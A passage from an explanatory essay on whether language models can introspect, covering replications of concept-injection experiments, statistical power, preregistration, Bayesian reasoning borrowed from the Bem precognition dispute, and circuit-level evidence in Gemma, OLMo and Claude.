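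Merrill concludes, with little confidence, that the ability Lindsey measured comes from Anthropic's post-training. The experiment is evidence against the strong claim that any large model with post-training will pass Lindsey's test at about two thirds of its depth. It can't show that post-training makes the difference, because Claude and Llama also differ in architecture, training data and probably size. Differences in post-training could also be used to explain any failure in a model from outside Anthropic, just as advocates of ESP could blame any failed ganzfeld study on its departures from standard procedure.

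Results for Qwen2.5-72B conflict in a similar way. Singh and colleagues found that the model almost never reported an injection, while Pearson-Vogel and colleagues measured accuracies of 79 to 94 percent. Those higher figures come from prompts that included a document. Without one, accuracy was 55 percent, so the two results agree fairly well when the prompts are alike. Nearly any document helped this model, including filler, so it is doubtful that the content of the explanation raised its accuracy.

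*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* reports less sensitivity to prompts, finding that detection in Gemma 3 27B and Qwen3-235B holds up fairly well when the wording changes.

### Shiller's survey

On 4 December 2026, Shiller published the broadest set of replications so far. For Eleos AI, an organisation that studies the possible welfare of AI systems, Shiller reran the existing versions of the injection test on a wide range of models and made the code and data public. Because a single team applied the same methods to every model, differences in software and scoring can't explain differences between the models' results.

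The survey also examines how training can complicate null results. Developers often train models to deny having thoughts or feelings. A model might deny an injected thought because of that training, even if some part of its processing registers the injection. Its denial would then be as hard to interpret as a "yes" from a model biased toward answering yes.

Shiller finds the results "fairly messy" but concludes that other factors can account for much of what looks like introspection, which generally undermines the case for it. He explicitly assumes that we should not expect current training to produce introspection anyway. A reader who did expect it would have less reason to prefer the rival explanations merely because they are sufficient. Even with this assumption, Shiller does not claim that other factors account for all of the apparent introspection, and he considers a definite verdict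 out of reach.

### Claims that outsiders cannot test

Shiller thinks the most plausible candidates for introspection are models that only their developers can examine. Only Anthropic, for example, can inject a vector into Claude's activations. Lindsey found the strongest effects in Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, but describes the ability even in those models as "highly unreliable and context-dependent". No outside group has been able to repeat that experiment, with the original settings or any others.

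In a discussion under Merrill's post, a commenter whose paper is *Introspection or entropy?* suggested that shifts in uncertainty and leaks of the injected concept, rather than post-training, explain the results in open-weight models. Merrill liked the explanation but replied that it could not settle the question about post-training, since the sample contained no Anthropic model. The decisive experiment would be to run the mismatch test, which asks about one concept while injecting another, on Claude, and both agreed that only Anthropic could do it.

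This is a problem even when the developer is honest and careful, because careful work can still contain a flaw, as Lederman and Mahowald found when they rewrote their prompts for Qwen. Anyone with enough computing power can try a fifth or sixth version of those prompts, but for Claude, the number of alternative explanations tested depends on how much time Anthropic's own researchers spend on them.

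Shiller argues that researchers with special access must now show that their models differ from others. This seems fair where open-weight models produce the same pattern of answers for ordinary reasons. But Lindsey's control trials and unrelated questions already show part of this. Results for Claude are still missing on some tests that caused trouble for open-weight models, including the mismatch test, the question about another model's thoughts, and the three-way choice between an injection, a manipulated prompt and neither.

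Anthropic could allow outside tests without releasing Claude's parameters. Critics would write the prompts and choose the controls, and a public source of random numbers would select the concepts. Anthropic's staff would run the injections, and a program would send every reply directly to a public archive, as the Transparent Psi Project did with its data. Judges outside the company would score the replies. Because Anthropic would still control the injections, an auditor would also have to check that staff injected the right vector on the right trials.

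### How many trials a replication needs

A replication can fail simply because it is too small. *Power* is the probability that an experiment gives a significant result if the effect is real and has a certain size. To compare two rates, $p_1$ and $p_2$, with 80 percent power at the 5 percent significance level, a researcher needs about

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\bigl[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\bigr]}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}$$

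independent trials in each group. The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the power. Suppose one model succeeds on 20 percent of trials and another on 10 percent. Then

$$n = \frac{7.84 \times (0.16 + 0.09)}{0.01} \approx 196,$$

or about 200 trials per model. The number grows quickly as the difference shrinks:

| Rates to tell apart | Trials per group |
|---|---|
| 30% and 10% | about 60 |
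| 20% and 10% | about 200 |
| 15% and 10% | about 680 |
| 12% and 10% | about 3,800 |

Lindsey used 50 trials for each setting. With 50 trials per group, the statistical power to distinguish a rate of 20 percent from a rate of 10 percent is only 29 percent, so an experiment would miss a real difference of this size about seven times out of ten. Someone who ran 50 trials on each of two models would therefore learn very little from finding no significant difference.

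These numbers apply only if every trial uses a different concept. With four trials per concept and a correlation of 0.4 between trials on the same concept, the design effect is 2.2, so each group needs about 440 trials on 110 concepts.

A replication that finds no effect should report how large an effect it could have missed. Suppose a new experiment gives 8 successes in 200 injection trials and 6 false claims in 200 control trials. The difference is 1 percentage point, with a 95 percent interval from about −3 to 5. This is good evidence against an effect of 20 points at this setting. If the paper reported only "no significant difference", readers could not tell this result from that of a much smaller experiment.

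### What to write down beforehand

A preregistration is a dated public record of a research plan that the researcher files before collecting the data. To be useful for an injection experiment, it should contain:

1. The claim, and a result that would count against it. "Model X can introspect" is too vague. "Model X claims detection at least 10 points more often on injection trials than on control trials" can fail.
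2. The exact model version, the numerical precision of its parameters and the code that adds the vector.
3. The full prompts, including the control prompts.
4. The layer and strength, or the rule for choosing them on a separate set of concepts.
5. The list of concepts and the way of drawing them at random.
6. The number of injection and control trials, and the rule for stopping.
7. The judge's instructions, what the judge is allowed to know, and how to count incoherent replies.
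8. The main analysis, including how it treats trials that share a concept.
9. A positive control, and what the researcher will conclude if it fails.

Researchers who have tested only one model should also say which other models, if any, their claim covers. If the claim is supposed to hold for all large models with post-training, a clear failure in Llama counts against it. If it covers only Claude, a failure in Llama doesn't count against it, and successes in open-weight models don't support it.

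Preregistration is easier to abuse with language models than with people. Secretly running a ganzfeld study before registering it would take months and dozens of volunteers, but an experimenter can run a complete language model experiment in an afternoon, look at the results, and register the plan only if they are good. If the concepts are drawn using public random numbers released after the registration date, a lucky result in the secret run won't carry over, because the registered run will use a new sample. Pilot runs are still useful for finding a workable prompt, and experimenters should state in the plan how many they ran.

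It also helps if people who expect opposite results sign the same plan, as they did for the Transparent Psi Project. Someone who thinks 8-bit compression or the wrong layer would make a test unfair can then say so before the experiment, when the plan is still easy to change.

Researchers sometimes have to change a preregistered plan. Pooley preregistered one kind of meta-analysis of the ganzfeld studies, realised that she had misunderstood the method, and did a systematic review instead. She cancelled the original plan on the registration site and explained the change in her thesis, so readers know that she chose the new method after extracting the data.

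## Known mechanisms and prior odds

A well-planned replication can show that an effect is real and how large it is. Under Bayes' rule, how much it should change our belief in introspection also depends on how plausible introspection was beforehand and how well other explanations predict the same result.

### Odds and likelihood ratios

For two hypotheses $H_1$ and $H_2$ and some data $D$,

$$\frac{P(H_1\mid D)}{P(H_2\mid D)} = \frac{P(H_1)}{P(H_2)} \times \frac{P(D\mid H_1)}{P(D\mid H_2)}.$$

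The first fraction on the right is the *prior odds*, which express how plausible $H_1$ was relative to $H_2$ before the experiment. The second is the *likelihood ratio*, which is how many times more probable the data are under $H_1$ than under $H_2$. Their product is the *posterior odds*. If the prior odds on introspection against a rival explanation are 1 to 4, and a result is 12 times as probable under introspection as under the rival, the posterior odds are 3 to 1.

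A p-value involves only one hypothesis. *Why Psychologists Must Change the Way They Analyze Their Data* (Wagenmakers, Wetzels and colleagues, 2011) gives the example of a lottery winner accused of cheating. Winning by luck is very improbable, but that is no evidence of cheating if obtaining the winning number in advance is even less probable.

### The dispute over Bem's results

In response to Bem's nine experiments on precognition, Wagenmakers and his co-authors illustrated a sceptic's position by giving precognition a prior probability of $10^{-20}$. Nobody has explained how a future event could affect the brain. Casinos also still make money, even though a gambler who foresaw roulette colours 53.1 percent of the time, Bem's hit rate for erotic pictures, could start with €100, bet €10 at a time and have a 48.6 percent chance of reaching €1 million before going broke. With this prior, data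 19 times as probable under precognition as under chance would raise the probability of precognition only to $1.9 \times 10^{-19}$.

Their reanalysis of Bem's data did not use this prior. It calculated a *Bayes factor*, which is a likelihood ratio for a hypothesis that allows a range of effect sizes. "Precognition exists" does not predict a particular hit rate, so the analyst has to decide how probable each effect size $\delta$ would be if it did exist. With $f(\delta)$ for that distribution, the Bayes factor is

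$$B = \frac{\int P(D\mid\delta)\,f(\delta)\,d\delta}{P(D\mid\delta=0)}.$$

Wagenmakers and colleagues used a standard default for $f$. Of ten tests, one gave what they call "substantial" evidence for precognition and three gave substantial evidence against it. In the other six, the data favoured one side by a factor of less than three. Bem's first experiment had a p-value of 0.01, but its Bayes factor was only 1.6.

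In *Must Psychologists Change the Way They Analyze Their Data?*, Bem, Utts and Johnson (2011) replied that the default prior on effect sizes was unrealistic. It put 57 percent of its probability on effects of at least 0.8 standard deviations, and 6 percent on effects above 10. Effects in psychology are typically 0.2 to 0.3, and Bem's averaged 0.22. When a prior puts most of its probability on huge effects, a small observed effect counts in favour of chance. They therefore chose a prior with 90 percent of its probability on effects of 0.5 or less, in either direction.

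| Bayes factor for precognition | Default distribution | Distribution chosen by Bem and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 1.64 | 4.94 |
| Ninth experiment | 5.88 | 10.12 |
| All nine combined | 0.63 | 13,669 |

The criticism of the default seems fair, since nobody expected precognition to be that strong. But both combined figures come from multiplying nine separate factors, which treats each experiment's effect size as unrelated to the others. If all nine experiments shared one effect size, the right figure could be very different.

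The calculation also doesn't adjust for how Bem chose his analyses. Wagenmakers and colleagues objected that he had tried several kinds of pictures and looked for sex differences, so he could have built a different story around other results. Bem and colleagues answered that four of the nine experiments were replications of others in the set. Wagenmakers explains in Bayesian Spectacles' *Yes, Psychologists Must Change the Way They Analyze Their Data* that his group wrote a rebuttal defending its conclusion but never submitted it to a journal. A later paper, *Why Bayesian Psychologists Should Change the Way They Use the Bayes Factor*, criticises psychologists for not turning what they know into a prior distribution and for using poorly calibrated defaults.

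Both Bayes factors compare precognition only with chance, a more basic problem that neither distribution solves. Wagenmakers and colleagues estimate that about 2,000 participants, with the effect from Bem's first experiment, would give a factor of about $10^{24}$. That would overcome even a prior of $10^{-20}$ for precognition, provided that the experiment was purely confirmatory and conducted with the utmost care. But suppose a sceptic sees a 1 in 1,000 chance of an unnoticed flaw that would produce the same hit rate. The flaw is then $10^{17}$ times as probable as precognition before the experiment, and because both predict the same results, adding participants doesn't change that ratio. The critic George Price, whom Wagenmakers and colleagues quote, said that 1,000 experiments with enormous combined odds would not impress him, but "just one good experiment" would.

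### When more trials add nothing

Suppose that introspection and a general yes-bias both predict that a model will say yes on 20 percent of injection trials and almost never on control trials. If the model says yes on $x$ of $n$ injection trials, the likelihood ratio is

$$\frac{0.2^x \times 0.8^{\,n-x}}{0.2^x \times 0.8^{\,n-x}} = 1,$$

whatever $x$ and $n$ are. A million trials would measure the 20 percent very precisely and rule out luck, but would not change the odds between the two explanations.

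To change those odds, the researcher needs a design for which the explanations predict different rates. One option is to inject the same vectors but ask an unrelated control question on which the model's "no" is about equally weak. The yes-bias again predicts 20 percent. Introspection might predict 2 percent, allowing for occasional mistakes. With 50 trials, each using a different concept, the likelihood ratio in favour of introspection is

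$$\left(\frac{0.02}{0.20}\right)^{x}\left(\frac{0.98}{0.80}\right)^{50-x}.$$

| Yes answers in 50 trials | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|
| 1 | about 2,100 to 1 for introspection |
| 5 | about 11 to 1 for the yes-bias |
| 10 | about 3 million to 1 for the yes-bias |

Five yes answers would be a rate of 10 percent, which neither explanation predicted, so the ratio of 11 means only that the yes-bias fits less badly than introspection does. One yes answer would favour introspection over this particular yes-bias, but it would equally favour any other explanation that predicts 2 percent.

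The researcher should also fix the predictions in advance, for the reason that came up in the dispute over Bem. If the yes-bias explanation allows any rate from 0 to 100 percent, all equally probable, then every count of yes answers from 0 to 50 has a probability of 1 in 51, and exactly one yes answer favours introspection by only 19 to 1 instead of 2,100 to 1. A vague explanation is harder to refute, but it gains less support from data that fit it.

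### What a physical route does to the odds

The prior for ESP is low largely because ESP has no accepted mechanism. Language models do have a mechanism that makes some access to an earlier internal state physically possible. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) describes the activations at each token as a shared memory, called the *residual stream*, which every layer reads from and writes to, so a vector injected at one layer affects all the later ones. A prior like $10^{-20}$ for such access would therefore be absurdly low.

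However, the rival explanations also depend on the residual stream. An injected vector can bias a model toward answering "yes" only by affecting the layers that determine the answer. The existence of this route therefore makes both introspection and a yes-bias much more plausible than telepathy, but hardly changes the odds of introspection relative to a yes-bias.

Later layers also receive much information that a model never reports. In Ferrara's experiments, simple classifiers could detect altered activations in models whose own answers about them were no better than chance. To find out whether a model uses this information when it reports on itself, researchers have to trace what happens between the injection and the answer.

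### Evidence carriers and gates in Gemma

Macar and colleagues did this for Gemma 3 27B in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*. They injected 500 concepts at layer 37 of 62 and used an interpretability tool to break down the later layers' activity into *features*, patterns that often correspond to a particular kind of text or topic. They found two groups of features that matter for detection:

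- *Evidence carriers* respond to the injection, mostly in the layers just after it. Each becomes more active as the strength increases in its preferred direction. There are hundreds of thousands of them, and some are specific to a topic, such as geological terms for "granite".
- *Gates* come later and push the model towards answering no. The leading gate is most active when there is no injection, and becomes less active as the strength increases in either direction.

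The evidence carriers suppress the gates, which allows the model to answer "yes." Macar and colleagues tested this by changing the features directly. Resetting the leading gates to their no-injection values reduced detection from 39.5 to 10.1 percent. Copying the gates' values from injection trials into trials without an injection led the model to falsely claim detection up to 25.1 percent of the time. Removing the evidence carriers for the leading gate roughly doubled that gate's activity. Removing the 200 features that most directly promote "yes" made no meaningful difference.

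Naming the concept depended much less on the gates. With a scripted claim of detection, the model named the right concept 57.7 percent of the time, and 46.2 percent of the time after the researchers reset the gates. This supports the earlier evidence that detection and identification are separate abilities.

The simplest yes-bias explanation is that some concept vectors point partly in a direction that promotes "yes". To test this, Macar and colleagues took pairs of concepts and injected the difference between their vectors, once with each sign. If only one direction mattered, at most one of the two injections could produce a "yes". In pairs of easily detected concepts, both injections did so 23.3 percent of the time, so a single "yes" direction can't be the whole explanation. But the result is compatible with a broader yes-bias, in which disturbances in many directions weaken a default "no".

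### Preference training and the default "no"

The detection rates have to be read together with the false-positive rates:

| Version of Gemma 3 27B | Strength | Claims detection, injection trials | Claims detection, control trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before post-training | up to 4 | 39.5–41.7% | 42.3% |
| After post-training | 2 | 10.8% | 0% |
| After post-training, refusal direction removed | 2 | 63.8% | 7.3% |

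The first version often reports detecting an injection, but its reports do not distinguish injection trials from control trials. For the third version, the researchers removed a direction in the activations that controls refusals, because they suspected that training a model to deny having thoughts also suppresses true reports.

A lower response threshold could explain the rise in detection from 10.8 to 63.8 percent without any increase in sensitivity. In the equal-variance model from signal detection theory, a detection rate of 63.8 percent and a false-positive rate of 7.3 percent give a sensitivity ($d'$) of 1.8. With the same $d'$ and a threshold high enough to reduce detection to 10.8 percent, the false-positive rate would be about 0.1 percent, which is hard to tell from zero.

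Macar and colleagues also trained a *bias vector*, which they added to the activations on every trial, with or without an injection. They trained it on 400 concepts and tested it on 100 others. The detection rate rose by 74.7 percentage points, and the share of injection trials in which the model both detected the injection and identified the concept correctly rose by 54.7 points. There were no false positives.

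Since the bias vector is identical on all trials, it carries no information about whether there is an injection. It must make the model use information that the injection already provides. This is strong evidence that Gemma can detect more than its ordinary answers show. But the training only taught the model to distinguish injections from undisturbed trials, so the result doesn't show whether it could distinguish injections from other oddities.

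To find out when the ability appears, the researchers tested OLMo 3.1 32B, whose developers have published versions from successive stages of training. In one stage, the model learns to imitate sample replies. In the next, called direct preference optimization (DPO), it sees pairs of replies and learns to favour the better one. They also retrained the model from the end of the imitation stage in several ways:

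| OLMo 3.1 32B | Detection rate minus false-positive rate |
|---|---|
| Published version after imitation | −11.5 points |
| Published version after DPO | +9.8 points |
| Retrained with DPO | +14.4 points |
| Retrained to imitate the better replies only | −13.5 points |
| Retrained with DPO, preferences shuffled | +0.6 points |

The comparison between better and worse replies therefore seems to matter, and no particular subject area in the training data was necessary.

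In the models with negative scores, an injection made claims of detection *less* common, so it was already affecting the answer before DPO. The false-positive rate was high at that stage and close to zero after DPO. One possible explanation is that a disturbance weakens whatever answer the model would otherwise give, and DPO changes that answer from a frequent yes to a firm no. Preference training might then produce the default "no", not an ability to monitor internal states.

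The gates fit this explanation, since the leading gate's pattern is much weaker in Gemma before post-training. But if the gates implemented a default "no" for every question, injections should also change some of Gemma's answers to unrelated factual questions to "yes", and Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues never saw this.

### Reportable representations in Claude

In July 2026, Anthropic published evidence about which internal representations Claude can put into words. Gurnee and colleagues calculated how a small change in the activations at layer $\ell$ and token $t$ affects the final layer at that token and later ones, averaged over 1,000 prompts:

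$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right], \qquad t' \ge t.$$

Combining $J_\ell$ with the step that turns final activations into logits gives one vector for each token in the model's vocabulary. Adding a token's vector to the activations makes the model more likely, on average, to produce that token now or later. The *J-space* is the set of activation patterns formed by combining a small number of these vectors, usually no more than 25.

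Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) describes an experiment in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 silently chose a sport and then named it. Replacing the "soccer" vector with the "rugby" vector made Claude answer rugby. The researchers then made concept vectors using Lindsey's method and split each one into a J-space part and a remainder. The J-space part accounted for only 6 to 7 percent of a typical vector's variance, but swapping it put the new concept among the model's five most likely answers on 59 percent of trials, compared with 5 percent when they swapped the remainder.

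They also ran a version of the injected-thought test in which the vector was active only during the user's message and Claude's claim of detection was already written. Claude named the injected concept on most trials. After an injection of "lightning", it produced the word when asked what the thought was, but not earlier in the reply. Without an injection, its most likely answer was "elephant", which was already prominent in the J-space while Claude processed the question. Even a wrong guess about an injection may therefore reflect something in the model's internal state.

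This test provides no detection rate or false-positive rate because the claim of detection was scripted. It is evidence about where the concept names come from. Some of the result follows from the method. The researchers chose the J-space vectors for their tendency to make the model say particular words, so removing those vectors from a concept should leave a remainder that does little to produce the concept's name.

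The J-space contains representations that Claude can name, and Claude also uses them in reasoning. Asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has, Claude answered 8, but replacing "spider" with "ant" in the J-space changed its answer to 6. Across 50 such two-step questions, these swaps produced the answer that fitted the new concept 70 percent of the time. Such use in reasoning makes it more plausible that some of Claude's reports are grounded in its internal states.

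One finding may favour a less introspective account of detection. Gurnee and colleagues showed Claude a Spanish passage with a French sentence inserted and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space. Claude then said the passage was in French but still noticed that it switched languages, so noticing the anomaly apparently did not depend on the J-space. If noticing an injection works similarly, a model could detect it through automatic processing and use the J-space only to name the concept. This is speculative, because noticing an odd sentence and noticing an altered activation may involve different mechanisms.

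The most suggestive result comes from trials in which Claude was told to copy a sentence without thinking about a particular concept. The concept usually appeared in the J-space anyway. Words beginning with "fail" appeared on 93 percent of these trials and "damn" on 82 percent, compared with 17 and 30 percent before post-training. Neither appeared when Claude was told to think about the concept. The researchers tentatively call this a trace of metacognition, but acknowledge that the instruction, not the failure, may have caused the words to appear. Comparing successful and failed attempts under the same instruction would help separate these explanations.

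The paper changed partly in response to questions that Dehaene and Naccache put to Lindsey, as they note in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026). Anthropic has released code for applying the method to open-weight models, so others can check whether those models have a similar structure.

### What circuit evidence would have to show

Singh and colleagues welcome the work on Gemma as a first step towards the kind of evidence they want. But they argue it doesn't show whether the circuit monitors the model's own processing or performs ordinary, first-order anomaly detection.

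Finding the circuit rules out the possibility that the answers have no causal connection to the injection. It does not settle what the circuit detects, because a yes-bias and an anomaly detector would also need circuits. Three explanations predict different patterns of gate activity:

| Condition | Weakened default "no" | Detector of anything odd | Detector of internal changes |
|---|---|---|---|
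| Injection, question about injected thoughts | suppressed | suppressed | suppressed |
| Injection, unrelated question with a similarly weak "no" | suppressed | active | active |
| Strange text without an injection, question about injected thoughts | may be suppressed | suppressed | active |

Published experiments on the gates mostly test the first row, where all three explanations predict the same result. Testing the second row requires a question for which the same gates normally support the answer "no". Testing the third requires text that disturbs the model about as much as an injection does, but produces activations that a classifier can tell apart from injected ones. If the classifier can't tell them apart, even a good detector of internal changes might fail the test.

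Singh and colleagues' stronger standard requires a monitoring process that can fail while the processing it monitors stays intact. Testing for this requires a further experiment. A researcher could disable the proposed monitoring circuit and check whether the model's reports about injections get worse while it still answers questions and notices nonsensical sentences as well as before. If the model also became worse at noticing nonsensical sentences, the circuit would look more like a general anomaly detector.

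Injected vectors are also artificial, and a circuit that responds to them may do something different in normal use. To test this, a researcher could use an internal state that varies without intervention, such as how strongly the model favours one answer over another. If changing the circuit altered the model's reports of that preference but not the preference itself, this would be evidence that the model uses the circuit to report on its ordinary internal states.
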